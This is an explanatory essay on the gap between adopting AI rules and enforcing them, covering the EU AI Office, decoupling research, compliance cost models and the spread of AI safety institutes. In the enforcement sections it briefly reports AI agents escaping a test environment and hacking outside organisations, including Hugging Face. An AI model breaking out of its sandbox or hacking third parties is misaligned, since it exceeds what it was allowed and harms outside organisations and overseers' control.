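# AI safety institutions on paper and in practice: when formal adoption outruns enforcement capacity

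## Formal adoption, enforcement capacity and the gap between them

The European Union's AI Act sets duties for companies that build, sell or use artificial intelligence, and it has taken effect in stages since August 2024. On 2 August 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive body, gained the power to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose AI models, which can perform many different tasks and include the models behind chatbots. The Commission can now fine a company that breaks these rules up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is larger. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) puts the maximum fine for Alphabet, Google's parent company, at more than €9 billion. The unit that evaluates the most advanced models had 36 employees when the Commission gained these powers, according to The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement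 powers on Sunday*.

Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, obtained slightly different figures from a Commission official: 38 people in the safety team, 34 in the regulation and compliance team, and 145 in the whole AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. On either set of figures, headcount alone is little guide to enforcement capacity, because the Act's heaviest duties fall on a small number of companies, which a small expert team could in principle monitor well. Whether this team can do so depends above all on how much the companies let it see and whether its superiors will back it in a dispute.

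The same gap between formal adoption and enforcement capacity recurs across AI governance. Governments have founded AI offices and safety institutes, legislatures have passed AI laws, and the leading AI companies have published policies on dangerous capabilities. Adopting any of these takes a vote, a signature or an announcement, but making them work takes years of recruitment and considerable conflict with people who don't want to be constrained.

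### Three terms

A formal institution is a body, law or written policy that an organisation has officially adopted, whether or not it affects anybody's conduct. Examples include the AI Office, the Act and the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary document that companies can use to show that they comply with the Act. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed the code. X signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta had signed none of it as of July 2026. The list of signatories shows which companies have adopted the code, but not whether they follow it. A signatory may follow all of the code or very little of it, and a company that refused to sign may behave much as the code recommends.

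Enforcement capacity is the ability to find violations and make violators change. It consists of legal power, staff, money, access to information and the willingness to impose sanctions. Willingness is easy to overlook because it appears in no statute or budget, yet a regulator that has many lawyers but fears litigation has far less capacity than its organisation chart suggests. Outside pressure also affects willingness. In a recent example from Soares, the Commission announced that it would fine Google €890 million under a different law, the Digital Markets Act, and Donald Trump, the US president, responded that Europe was "robbing" American firms and would pay "a very big price" for it. Officials who expect that reaction to every large fine have to weigh consequences unrelated to the merits of the case.

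Decoupling, a term from sociology, is a lasting gap between what an organisation has formally adopted and what it does. The duties of general-purpose model providers applied from August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until August 2026. Legislators planned that gap and gave it an end date, so it does not count as decoupling. It would count if another five years passed without any enforcement. No agreed threshold sets how long a gap must last to count, and people who disagree about a particular regulator are often disagreeing about how long it should be given to start enforcing.

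Decoupling can occur in both companies and regulators. A company may adopt a safety policy that its engineers ignore, and a regulator may have a mandate to inspect but never use it. The two tend to reinforce each other, since a company risks little by ignoring a policy that nobody checks.

### From rule to changed conduct

Between the adoption of a rule and a change in anybody's behaviour lies a sequence of steps:

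1. Rule: somebody writes down what people must do, precisely enough that a violation is recognisable.
2. Legal power: a law entitles a particular body to ask questions, inspect, give orders and punish.
3. Staff and money: that body employs people who can do the work, and can pay for equipment, experts and lawsuits.
4. Access to information: those people get to see the records, premises or machines in which a violation would show.
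5. Detection: they notice the violation and can prove it.
6. Decision: an official with the necessary authority rules that a violation took place, by a procedure that will survive an appeal.
7. Sanction: the body imposes a cost, such as a fine, an order or exclusion from the market.
8. Changed conduct: the violator stops, and others in the same position take notice.

Food inspection has all eight. Suppose a town's hygiene code requires restaurants to keep raw meat cold. If the code asks only for a "suitable" temperature, a cook with a lukewarm refrigerator can argue that it complies. If the code gives an exact figure but inspectors have no right to enter kitchens, they see only what owners choose to show them. If inspectors can enter but the town employs one for every four thousand restaurants, most kitchens will wait years for a visit. An inspector who has to telephone ahead gives the owner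 time to cool the refrigerator, and one without a thermometer can only estimate the temperature. Even a good report on warm meat has no effect while it waits with eight hundred others for a signature. If the eventual fine is lower than the price of a new refrigerator, an owner may reasonably choose to pay it every year instead of replacing the refrigerator.

A failure at any one of these points can prevent enforcement, even if the rest of the system works well. The town's hygiene code and food laboratory may both be excellent, but neither will help if inspectors cannot enter the kitchen.

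An invented example shows how the steps combine. Suppose inspectors visit one restaurant in ten each year, spot a warm refrigerator on half of their visits, and see one report in five end in a fine. An owner with a warm refrigerator then has a yearly risk of being fined of 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.2, or one in a hundred, so a €10,000 fine costs that owner €100 a year on average. Doubling the fine raises the average cost to €200. Hiring enough clerks to bring every report to a decision raises it to €500 without any change in the law. If any of the three probabilities is zero, the average cost is zero, however large the fine. Like the €10,000, the 3% in the AI Act is a ceiling on one factor, the size of the fine.

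The sum leaves out voluntary compliance. Most restaurants keep meat cold because they do not want to poison their customers, and many owners will buy a new refrigerator on an inspector's advice even when they face no fine. Restaurants may therefore still follow the rule when a step is broken, but enforcement is not the reason they do, and the few who would cut corners can do so.

AI models are harder to inspect than refrigerators, which anyone can check with a thermometer. Finding out whether a model can carry out a cyberattack takes specialists, computing power and access to a system that its owner controls. The EU has already had trouble with both the scope of its rules and access to models. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported in October that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on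 their own, that had hacked outside organisations. It was unclear whether the AI Act covers a model that escapes from its testing environment. Earlier in the year, according to The Next Web, the AI Office and its outside evaluators had struggled to get access to some of the most advanced models, including Anthropic's Mythos.

Detection can also depend on companies reporting their own incidents. In July 2026 two OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, an AI development platform. Brando Benifei, the European Parliament's lead member on AI, complained that "we learned of it from a corporate blog". Euractiv's *EXCLUSIF : L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* indicates that OpenAI also notified the EU of the hack under the Act, so the complaint may fit Parliament better than the Commission. In both cases, though, the information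 came from the company. A regulator that relied on such reports would learn mostly about incidents at honest companies.

### The bodies that do the enforcing

Five kinds of formal institution matter most in this field, and their weak points lie at different steps.

AI offices are central government bodies for AI, and the EU's AI Office has the strongest legal powers over model developers. National authorities, which the EU's AI Act calls market surveillance authorities, check most other AI systems on the market in each member state. Each state funds its own authorities, so their strength varies. The European Commission said in *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) that effective enforcement would depend on member states designating these authorities properly and giving them adequate resources.

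AI safety institutes are government bodies that test advanced models and advise on their risks, usually without the power to compel or punish. Their staff may be able to detect a dangerous capability but still need the developer's consent to look for it. According to Christoph, Britain, Japan, South Korea and the United States are among the countries that work with the EU on shared evaluation methods through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

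A safety framework is a policy in which an AI company states which model capabilities it treats as dangerous and what it will do when a model reaches them. The company can examine its own models whenever it likes, so access to information is not a problem. But the company also judges whether it has broken its own rules, which makes violations hard to establish and punish.

Data protection authorities (DPAs) are the independent national regulators that enforce the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law. They have little to do with AI safety as such, but they matter here because they have had the whole sequence of steps on paper since 2018, with fines of up to 4% of worldwide turnover, and have left a long record of what happened at each step. Christoph notes that critics have faulted some DPAs for limited resources and inconsistent application of the law.

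### Under construction, starved or for show

At least three quite different conditions can leave a regulator with a few dozen staff, a website full of guidance and no fines issued two years after its founding.

The body may still be being set up. Its founders intend it to act, funding is on the way, and its officials are spending the early years hiring, writing procedures and learning how the industry works. This slowness is normal and even prudent, because a regulator that fines a large company before its procedures are sound may well lose in court.

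Or the body may lack resources. Its officials want to act and the law allows them to, but the government or parliament that controls the budget gives them too few staff, or cannot pay for people with the right skills. They take up some complaints, drop others and take years to deal with the rest.

A body for show, by contrast, exists because the people with power over it wanted credit for creating it without the friction that would follow if it worked. The law behind it often shows this by setting duties without penalties, or penalties that no official has the authority to impose. Such a body can have a generous budget and spend years holding conferences and publishing reports without requiring anyone to do anything.

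Mistaking one of these conditions for another leads to the wrong remedy. A body under construction mainly needs time, and it would be unfair to judge it a failure after one year. A starved body needs money. A body for show would use extra money to produce more reports, and only new powers or new leadership would help. Evidence about an institution is therefore of limited use unless it helps distinguish the three, and much of the commonly cited evidence does not.

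Official statements cannot distinguish the three conditions, because leaders would make the same ones in each. Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, said in September 2026 that the AI Act was "not just a set of rules on paper anymore" (quoted in Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). That may well be true, but a spokesman for a regulator that enforced nothing would say much the same. A low number of fines is little better as evidence, because it fits all three conditions and also fits a regulator so effective that companies comply before it has to fine them.

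A regulator's conduct over time is better evidence of whether it was meant to enforce the law, particularly its use of powers that need few staff. A formal demand for documents takes a letter and somebody to read the reply, so a staff shortage is a poor excuse for never sending one. Officials who want to enforce the law but lack resources might be expected to pick a few cases and pursue them hard. Budget records also help, because they show how many posts a regulator requested and how many it received. Motives are much harder to establish, because a legislature has hundreds of members, some of whom vote for a law because they want it to work and others because they expect that it will not. The claim that a body was never meant to enforce the law is therefore safest when it is limited to the body's design and conduct and leaves out its founders' private hopes.

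The AI Office's first months give mixed evidence of whether it will use its powers. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers took effect. An office that existed only for show would have had little reason to act so quickly. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI providers, describes the supervision before the requests as very cooperative. But Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told Euractiv that the requests did not go to every provider, because the Commission had already been in close dialogue with some of them. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes such dialogues as the "first tool of choice". A dialogue backed by a credible fine can change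 a company's conduct faster than a lawsuit would, but one without that backing can go on indefinitely, and outsiders will not be able to tell the two apart for a long while.

Staffing is just as easy to misread. ABC News' *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026), an Associated Press report, said the EU was "now expanding" the AI Office by 38 people. According to Soares, the Commission had only proposed the 38 posts, and they still depended on the EU's 2027 budget. Officials fill posts like these within a year or so if a body is still being built, but if it is being starved of resources, the posts disappear during budget negotiations even though the announcement remains on the record.

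Some of the most useful evidence never becomes public. In September 2026 the Commission confirmed that OpenAI had filed an incident report about its agents' conduct, but Cornelißen writes that Regnier would not say when it had arrived. The Act requires providers of the most capable models to report serious incidents "without undue delay". Without the date, nobody outside the company and the Commission can tell whether OpenAI met that duty, or whether the Commission noticed a breach and let it pass.

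## Why organisations adopt rules they do not carry out

An organisation can gain a lot from adopting a rule it never applies. Investors, customers and governments can usually read the policy, but few of them see the work it covers, so the document alone may win their trust. Sociologists have studied this pattern since the 1970s, and economists have restated it in terms of costs and fines. Researchers disagree about how deliberate it is, which matters for enforcement because the threat of a fine works best on people who weigh costs and benefits.

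### Legitimacy without inspection

Meyer and Rowan's *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977) tries to explain why formal organisations were so widespread even though researchers who studied them kept finding that staff broke the rules and did not carry out decisions.

Meyer and Rowan begin with what a society expects a proper organisation to have, such as a personnel department in a large firm or a safety programme in a factory. They call these expectations "myths" because people take the value of such structures for granted, whatever their effect on the work. An organisation that adopts the structures becomes legitimate, and outsiders then assume that it is acting properly and ask fewer questions. One that lacks them looks negligent, so the owner of a building needs a No Smoking sign whether or not anyone enforces it.

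Legitimacy then brings resources. Banks lend more readily to an organisation with the right structures, and governments keep funding schools and hospitals almost automatically, whether or not pupils learn or patients recover. An organisation's survival can come to depend more on having the expected departments and programmes than on doing its work well.

Managers run into trouble when they try to carry out every rule. General rules don't always fit particular cases, so a curriculum that the government prescribes may not suit the children in the room. Rules from different sources also contradict one another. Strict supervision would only produce, in Meyer and Rowan's words, "a record of inefficiency and inconsistency". An organisation could refuse the rules, follow them rigidly and cut itself off from the outside world, admit that they don't work, or promise reform, but it would lose support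 in each case.

Most organisations therefore keep the formal structures but do not let them govern the work. Managers delegate to professionals, set vague goals and avoid collecting data on results. Meyer and Rowan give the example of hospitals, which "treat, not cure, patients". Because an inspection might expose the gap between structure and practice, organisations try to keep inspections rare or ceremonial. Accrediting agencies, boards of trustees and government departments go along with this, accepting credentials at face value because that is more predictable than checking. If that is right, a regulator's failure to get information may suit the regulator as well as the company.

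Meyer and Rowan expected organisations to adopt rules without carrying them out more often where results are hard to judge. Customers can inspect a car, so a car maker with bad brakes will lose them however good its organisation chart is. The quality of a high school's graduates is harder to inspect, and the results of government bureaucracies are similarly hard to appraise. An AI regulator is an extreme case, since its main product is harm that does not happen. The safety department of an AI company has the same difficulty, but its sales department does not.

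The 1977 article offers propositions and ideas for testing them, and it draws many of its examples from schools. It also predicts that organisations in the same field will come to resemble each other, which sociologists call isomorphism. It is much less useful for explaining why one organisation carries out its policy while another under the same pressure does not.

### Plans that companies announced and did not use

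Large American companies provided a test. In the 1980s, pension funds and other big investors wanted proof that executives were working for shareholders, and two policies became popular ways of giving it. Under a long-term incentive plan, a company ties part of its executives' pay to its performance, for example by granting them shares. In a buyback, the company spends spare cash on its own shares, which leaves executives less money for acquisitions and perks.

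Westphal and Zajac (1994), in *Substance and Symbolism in CEOs' Long-Term Incentive Plans*, found that many companies adopted incentive plans without using them, most often where the chief executive was powerful and past performance was poor. Early adopters were more likely to use the plans. Later adopters seem to have wanted legitimacy, as Meyer and Rowan would predict once a structure has become expected.

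In *Decoupling Policy from Practice* (2001), Westphal and Zajac turned to share buybacks, following 412 large and medium-sized US companies from 1985 to 1991. These companies adopted 544 buyback programmes between September 1986 and December 1990, compared with 148 in the previous five years. In each year that a programme was open, companies bought on average 9% of the shares they could still buy under it. They had bought, on average, about 43% of the shares in their programmes of the previous ten years. Companies also often failed to use their incentive plans, granting no shares under 54% of them.

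To explain the differences, Westphal and Zajac built an index of the chief executive's power over the board. It combined the executive's time in office relative to the directors', the share of directors who had joined after the executive, whether the executive also chaired the board, and how much stock the directors owned. Companies with more powerful chief executives bought back less stock, but the effect was small. A one-unit rise in the index, roughly one standard deviation, went with a fall of 0.4 percentage points in the yearly buyback rate.

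Connections between companies had a larger effect. Directors often sit on several boards. Companies whose directors also served at firms that had bought back none of their announced shares bought about two percentage points less a year than companies whose linked firms had bought them all. Companies linked to firms with unused incentive plans also made less use of their buyback programmes. Directors seem to learn from each other that announcing a policy can be enough, and to apply this to other policies.

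Westphal and Zajac (1998), in *Symbolic Management of Stockholders*, studied more than 400 corporations over ten years and found that share prices could rise when a company adopted an incentive plan, even if it never used the plan. Adoption also made further reforms less likely. An unused policy can therefore do harm by removing the pressure for one that would work.

Companies may also have innocent reasons for not carrying out buybacks. A programme permits a company to buy shares but sets no date, and a price war or lawsuit may give managers good reason to keep the cash. Westphal and Zajac reply that such events should affect companies at random, whoever controls the board. That is a fair answer to the statistical pattern, but it doesn't establish the motive in any particular company. David Ikenberry, a finance professor at the University of Illinois, maintained that phantom programmes were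 rare and that most buybacks had sound economic motives, as Phys.org reported in *Study: Some stock repurchase plans just empty promises* (2009). The incentive plans are stronger evidence, because there are fewer ordinary business reasons for a board to adopt a pay plan and then grant nothing under it.

### Vague laws and courts that trust documents

Investors who feel deceived can sell their shares, but they cannot order a company to act, as courts can. In *Legal Ambiguity and Symbolic Structures* (1992) and later work on US civil rights law, the sociologist Lauren Edelman gave reasons to doubt that courts notice when a policy exists only on paper.

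Anti-discrimination law leaves largely open what an employer must do to show that it does not discriminate. Employers responded to the uncertainty by creating structures that outsiders could see, such as equal-opportunity offices, written policies and complaint procedures. Personnel professionals recommended the same measures across firms. The structures signalled attention to the law and left managers much of their old freedom over hiring and promotion. In a small liberal arts college that Edelman and colleagues studied, as Westphal and Zajac recount, an affirmative action officer issued policy statements that met the legal requirements but preserved discretion over the actual decisions.

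Judges had no precise definition of compliance. Over time they came to treat an employer's offices and procedures as evidence of fair treatment, often without asking whether they worked. In 1998 the US Supreme Court allowed employers to defeat some harassment claims by showing that they had taken reasonable care to prevent harassment and that the employee had unreasonably failed to use the complaint procedure. Employers with good procedures deserve that defence, but there is a danger that courts will accept any procedure. Edelman used the term "legal endogeneity" for the wider process in which organisations end up defining the laws meant to restrain them.

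This failure comes unusually late in the sequence from rule to changed conduct. The regulator has its powers and decides the case, but it finds that the company complied. Hiring more inspectors would not help, because they would be looking for the wrong thing. The EU's AI Act carries a similar risk, since companies can use the Code of Practice to show that they comply. Officials will have to judge whether the tests and safeguards in a company's documents work as intended.

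### Rules that people carry out to no effect

A company can also follow its policy fully and still fail to achieve the policy's purpose. Bromley and Powell (2012), in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, call this means–ends decoupling. They argue that it has become more common, and has greater consequences, than the older gap between policy and practice. Demands for transparency push organisations to follow their policies, even in fields where it is hard to tell whether this achieves the desired result.

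Suppose an AI company promises to test whether each new model could help a novice carry out a cyberattack, using a 500-question exam. The company gives every model the exam and publishes the scores, so an auditor finds that it has fully complied. But the public is no safer if the scores are a poor measure of what a novice could do with the model's help.

Bromley and Powell expect three consequences. First, the company's internal structure becomes more complex. In this example, when outsiders question the exam, the company adds a second one and a committee to compare the two. Second, each new doubt starts another round of reform. Third, the engineers who write up the results have less time to make the model safer, which was the original goal. Horneber (2025), in *Understanding the Implementation of Responsible Artificial Intelligence in Organizations*, finds both kinds of decoupling in earlier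 research on companies' AI ethics policies.

Strong enforcement closes only the gap between policy and practice. A regulator that fined companies for skipping a required exam would get more exams. But if the exam is poor, the fines may make matters worse, because companies would have less money and less reason to look for a better one.

### What a paper programme costs

Suppose, using invented figures, that a law requires thorough safety testing, and that real compliance costs a company €20 million. Paper compliance, with a policy document and a committee but very little testing, costs €2 million and carries a €300 million fine if the regulator catches it. If *p* is the chance that the company is caught and fined, paper compliance costs 2 + 300*p* million euros on average. This is less than the cost of real compliance as long as *p* is below 18/300, or 6%.

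As with the restaurant inspections, that chance is a product of several steps. If the regulator examines one company in five, recognises a paper programme half the time and carries half of those cases through to a fine, *p* is 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 5%. The paper version then costs €17 million on average, and a company that cares only about money will choose it. If the regulator instead carries eight in ten of those cases through to a fine, *p* rises to 8%, the average cost rises to €26 million, and the same company will do the testing.

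Delay weakens a fine. A company that discounts future money at 10% a year values a €300 million fine due in five years at about €186 million today. This raises the threshold, the probability of a fine above which compliance pays, from 6% to nearly 10%. Reputation can lower the threshold, but only if outsiders can tell real compliance from compliance on paper. Otherwise both earn the same trust. If some customers could tell, and real compliance brought in an extra €6 million of profit, the threshold for an immediate fine would fall from 6% to 12/300, or 4%.

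The same calculation explains why the company writes a policy at all. Anyone can see when a policy is missing. If not having one raised the chance of a fine to 50%, the expected fine would be €150 million, far more than the €2 million the documents cost.

In this example the regulator alone determines *p*. In *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance*, Burnat and Davidson (2026) model a case in which the company influences it too. A developer sells an AI system to a customer that uses it. The developer decides how open the system will be to outside checks and how much to spend on reducing harm, and the customer then decides how closely to monitor the system. Openness and monitoring both raise the chance that evidence of a violation exists, and the ordinary penalty depends on that evidence.

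In the model, customers buy only if the developer offers some minimum of openness, such as documentation and standard evaluations. The developer offers only that minimum, because more openness would cost money and make a penalty more likely. It then reduces harm only as far as the expected penalty makes worthwhile. When this reduction falls short of the best level for society, Burnat and Davidson call the result "proxy compliance". Lock-in makes the problem worse because a customer that has built its work around one system cannot credibly threaten to leave. Evidence of harm is then less useful to the customer, so it monitors less.

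In their numerical example, harm has a probability of 0.6 if the developer does nothing, and preventing all of it would be best for society. Burnat and Davidson compare three settings:

| Setting | Cost of switching | Independent audit | Customer's monitoring | Reduction in harm | Remaining probability of harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High lock-in, no audit | 9 | 0 | 0.03 | 0.23 | 0.37 |
| Easier switching only | 1 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.33 | 0.27 |
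| Easier switching and audit | 1 | 1 | 0.00 | 0.60 | 0.00 |

The developer in this example reduces harm until the reduction roughly matches its exposure to enforcement. Minimum openness alone gives an exposure of 0.18, so if its customers never checked, the developer would cut the probability of harm by only 0.18. An independent audit that added 0.42 would bring the cut to the full 0.6, even if its customers were locked in. In the model, audits that the developer cannot control are the most powerful single remedy.

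The monitoring column shows why activity can be a misleading measure of enforcement. Monitoring is close to zero in the worst setting, where customers have given up, and exactly zero in the best, where there is no harm left to find.

Burnat and Davidson chose their figures for illustration rather than estimating them from data. They also assume that there is only one developer, that there is no second round in which a bad reputation could hurt it, and that everyone knows the risk in advance. The last assumption is strong for advanced AI, where much of the dispute is about how large the risk is. Burnat and Davidson acknowledge that an audit can itself become a ceremony, in which case it adds little to the developer's exposure.

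### When more rules might mean less control

Frimpong (2026), in *The Governance Inversion Hypothesis*, predicts that under some conditions, more formal governance leaves an organisation with less control over its AI systems than it had before. If this is right, decoupling can do more harm than wasting money on rules that have no effect.

Frimpong describes four ways this could happen. Authority becomes fragmented, as when a bank splits responsibility for an AI system that assesses loans among its technology, compliance, legal and data teams, and no single team can switch it off. Symbolic structures, such as ethics committees without a veto, multiply. Control moves outside the organisation because it relies on vendors for models and help with compliance, though it remains answerable for the results. Decisions slow down because every intervention has to pass through several layers of approval.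 Frimpong expects the effect to be strongest where systems are complex, organisations depend heavily on vendors and internal authority was already weak.

Frimpong sets out these ideas as six propositions, which he calls exploratory, and the article contains no data to test them. They are plausible, and most people who have worked in a large organisation will recognise the slow approvals. But an organisation with dangerous or complicated systems will probably set up more committees and also find those systems harder to control. A survey that found committees and weak control in the same places would therefore not be enough to show that the committees caused the weak control.

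The two 2026 accounts make different assumptions about organisations. Burnat and Davidson assume a developer that acts as one calculating person and knows what it is leaving undone. Frimpong assumes an organisation whose parts get in each other's way, so rules can go unimplemented without anyone intending it. The accounts also differ on the effects of stricter formal requirements. In Burnat and Davidson's model, raising the minimum level of openness makes the developer reduce harm further, although customers then monitor less. Frimpong would expect the organisations using AI to lose control as their formal duties increase. Both could be right about different parties, because developers could make safer products while their customers understand those products less. A useful test would measure how long organisations take to suspend a faulty system before and after they add layers of oversight.

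### Faking it and muddling through

Real companies are often less coherent than the calculating company used in models. Meyer and Rowan wrote that the good faith around ceremonial structures was "in no way fraudulent". People inside an organisation may believe in its policy and work hard to make things run. Later researchers, including Westphal and Zajac, put more weight on powerful people protecting their interests.

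Crilly, Zollo and Hansen (2012), in *Faking It or Muddling Through?*, tested whether decoupling is always intentional. They studied 17 multinational companies in seven industries, conducting 169 interviews with executives and 190 with outsiders such as campaign groups, regulators and unions. They grouped companies of similar size in the same industry into pairs and threes, so that those in each group faced much the same pressure to act responsibly towards society and the environment. All 17 had adopted ethical codes and published social reports, and 16 had joined the UN Global Compact, a voluntary pledge of responsible conduct. The one that had not joined was among those that carried out their policies most fully.

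Crilly and colleagues found two routes to decoupling. Where outsiders knew little about what went on inside companies, managers deliberately carried out the policy if they thought it served the company's interests and faked it if they did not. Where outsiders made incompatible demands, decoupling could emerge without anyone choosing it, which Crilly and colleagues call muddling through. Managers in different units interpreted the demands differently and responded in their own ways, and together their responses did not amount to the policy that headquarters had announced.

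Their scores for individual companies illustrate the distinction. Outsiders knew the three high-technology companies well but disagreed about what these companies owed society. The company whose managers agreed among themselves carried out its policy, the one with partial agreement partly carried it out, and the one whose managers disagreed did not. In the food industry, where outsiders were easier to mislead, managers at both companies disagreed among themselves. Only the company that saw social responsibility chiefly as a source of new business carried out its policy, while the other saw it chiefly as a way to reduce risk.

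Other cases fit less well. Two companies in the extractive industry had identical scores on all four conditions that Crilly and colleagues measured, yet one implemented its policy fully and the other hardly at all. The study covered only 17 companies, so a few exceptions matter. It also concerns voluntary commitments, and managers might take legal duties with large fines more seriously. Motives are hard to establish from interviews, because an executive who had faked a policy would have good reason to blame confusion.

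Still, the finding limits what the 6% threshold can explain. In a company that is muddling through, perhaps nobody has made the calculation. The head of a subsidiary may have to pay for testing out of the unit's own budget while headquarters would pay any fine, so adopting the rule only on paper is cheaper for that manager at every value of *p*. A larger fine would change what such a company does only if it led headquarters to take charge. A regulator might achieve more by requiring the company to name one senior person who is responsible for the rule and has the money and authority to carry it out.

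## How governments copy each other's AI institutions

All 40 countries that Zeng, Lu and colleagues (2025) compared in *AI Governance InternationaL Evaluation Index (AGILE Index) 2025* had published a national AI strategy. Some strategies resemble one another even in the names of the institutions they propose. Ghana and Rwanda, for example, each planned a Responsible AI Office. Governments, like companies, gain credit for having the structures others expect, and the quickest way to get one is to copy someone else's design.

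### Three pressures to look alike

The best-known account of why organisations become alike is *The Iron Cage Revisited* (1983), by the sociologists Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell. It identifies three pressures. An online post about the article, *We ask...why there is such startling homogeneity of organizational forms and practices*, quotes the definitions.

Coercive isomorphism, which "stems from political influence and the problem of legitimacy", occurs when an organisation changes because somebody it depends on demands it. The EU's AI Act puts this kind of pressure on the 27 member states by requiring each to designate national authorities to enforce it. *Developing countries are writing AI laws they cannot enforce* (Chowdhury and Das, 2026) reports that most missed the August 2025 deadline.

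In mimetic isomorphism, an organisation that does not know what will work copies one that seems to be doing well. In 2023 few governments knew how to test an advanced AI model, and Britain had just set up a body to do it. The OECD's *AI Security Institute (formerly AI Safety Institute, AISI)* (2026) describes the British institute as the model for those in the United States, Japan, Canada, France, South Korea and Singapore.

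Normative isomorphism spreads through the professions. People with the same training advise several governments in turn and bring the same idea of good practice to each. *The National AI Policy* (2023), from Rwanda's Ministry of ICT and Innovation, acknowledges the support of GIZ, Germany's development agency, and The Future Society, a non-profit that works on AI policy. Ghana and Bangladesh also worked with GIZ and with UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture.

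In practice the pressures overlap. GIZ only advises, but a government that hopes for German funding may treat the advice as a condition. Some advisers also have a stake in the result. Chowdhury and Das write that Nigeria's 2025 strategy followed a Google report recommending cloud services, which Google sells, and that Google committed US$2.1 million to developing the strategy.

Similarity alone does not prove copying, though. Boxenbaum, in *Isomorphism, Diffusion and Decoupling*, treats isomorphism (similarity between organisations) as a possible result of ideas spreading, and criticises researchers who used it to explain the spread. Two countries may build similar laboratories because testing AI models requires them.

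### Rewards for the look

In *Capability Traps?*, Pritchett, Woolcock and Andrews (2010) applied the idea to poor countries. They asked why governments that had taken part in decades of development programmes had gained so little ability to carry out policy. Part of their answer was isomorphic mimicry, in which a state adopts the outward form of institutions that work elsewhere, and the form hides the fact that its own do not work. In a later book chapter, *Looking like a state*, they describe this as "looks like" substituting for "does".

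An organisation can earn legitimacy by showing results or by pointing to a design that experts have approved elsewhere. In a weak state, results are slow and uncertain, whereas a ministry can have a design ready in months. If donors and ministers reward the design, a manager who copies it does as well as one who delivers results, and takes fewer risks. Staff then learn to follow the rules instead of solving problems. This can happen without anyone intending to deceive, and Pritchett and colleagues think development agencies mostly encourage it without meaning to.

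They also describe "premature load bearing", in which a new body takes on tasks too complex for it, fails, and loses the support it would have needed to improve. Bangladesh's AI policy of early 2026 may be an example. Chowdhury and Das, both former Bangladeshi civil servants, report that it proposes seven regulatory bodies, compulsory impact assessments for high-risk systems and an oversight committee with quasi-judicial powers. They expect one of the new bodies, the National Data Governance Authority, to start with about a dozen officials from the government's technology division, most of whom have no background in machine learning. Such officials could receive a company's impact assessment but would struggle to find problems in it.

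Pritchett and colleagues also used existing scores of government performance to estimate how long states take to become capable. On one of these, the 20 fastest-improving countries gained about 0.058 standard deviations a year between 1998 and 2008. At that pace, Haiti would need about 14 years to reach the median developing country and 22 to reach India. At its own average pace since independence in 1804, it would need more than 600 years to reach Singapore. Judging by these figures, a plan that gives a new regulator two or three years to become capable looks optimistic. They don't forecast how an AI regulator will develop, though, because the scores rest on subjective ratings and a single agency can improve faster than the state around it.

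Not all mimicry is harmful. Pritchett and colleagues give the example of hand washing, which can reduce infection even among people who don't know why it works.

### The spread of AI safety institutes

Britain founded its AI Safety Institute in November 2023, after the Bletchley Park summit, and built it from a taskforce that had been working since April. The United States announced its own institute the same month, so the OECD's description of Britain as the model fits the later institutes better than the American one. In November 2024 ten members formed the International Network of AI Safety Institutes: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States.

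In early 2025 Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. In December 2025, after a meeting in San Diego, the international network of AI safety institutes became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as its coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* presents the change as a renewed focus on the science of testing, while MLex's headline, *Global AI safety network latest to drop 'safety' from name*, emphasised the missing word. The network had the same ten members in 2026, when they met in Seoul alongside a machine-learning conference (AI Security Institute, 2026).

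The network's members can pool what they know about testing through technical workshops and comparisons of methods, which can improve detection. They have also published a list of agreed practices and open questions on automated tests of AI models, announced in NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas*. Decisions and sanctions remain with each government, and the members cannot together order a developer to hand over a model, stop a release or fine anybody. The EU can fine developers under its own law, but belonging to the same network does not give Kenya that power. If one member's laboratory finds a worrying result, no other member has to act.

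A testing method is one of the more useful things for a government to borrow. An institute with too few specialists to design its own test could still run one that British or Japanese researchers had designed, provided it could get access to the model. An office is harder to borrow because its effect depends on local law, a local budget and officials who are willing to use both.

### Missing offices and missing money

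Chowdhury and Das describe Rwanda as lacking the resources to carry out its AI policy. The government needed an estimated US$76.5 million over five years and had mobilised US$1.2 million as of 2023. They wrote in April 2026 that its Responsible AI Office had not yet opened.

The official record supports only part of this. The ministry's policy does recommend a Responsible AI Office, inside the ministry and within the first year, to coordinate the plan and monitor progress. The money figures match a May 2023 report in The New Times, a Kigali newspaper, which described at least US$1.2 million as "already funded or budgeted". That was less than 2% of the total, but it covers only the money in hand around the time the cabinet approved the policy, not anything Rwanda raised later. The Gates Foundation, for example, initially committed US$7.5 million to a hub in Rwanda that develops and deploys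 AI tools. The New Times' *Key projects as Rwanda's AI hub funding rises to Rwf25bn* reports that the hub's funding has since more than doubled. This money pays for using AI, though, and does little for oversight.

The office is a more doubtful case. In June 2024 Victor Muvunyi, a senior technologist at the ministry, told The New Times that the ministry had established an AI office. iAfrica reported in June 2026 that a new National Artificial Intelligence Agency would take over responsibilities from the ministry's AI Office. Some kind of office therefore seems to have existed, perhaps without the staff or standing planned in the policy.

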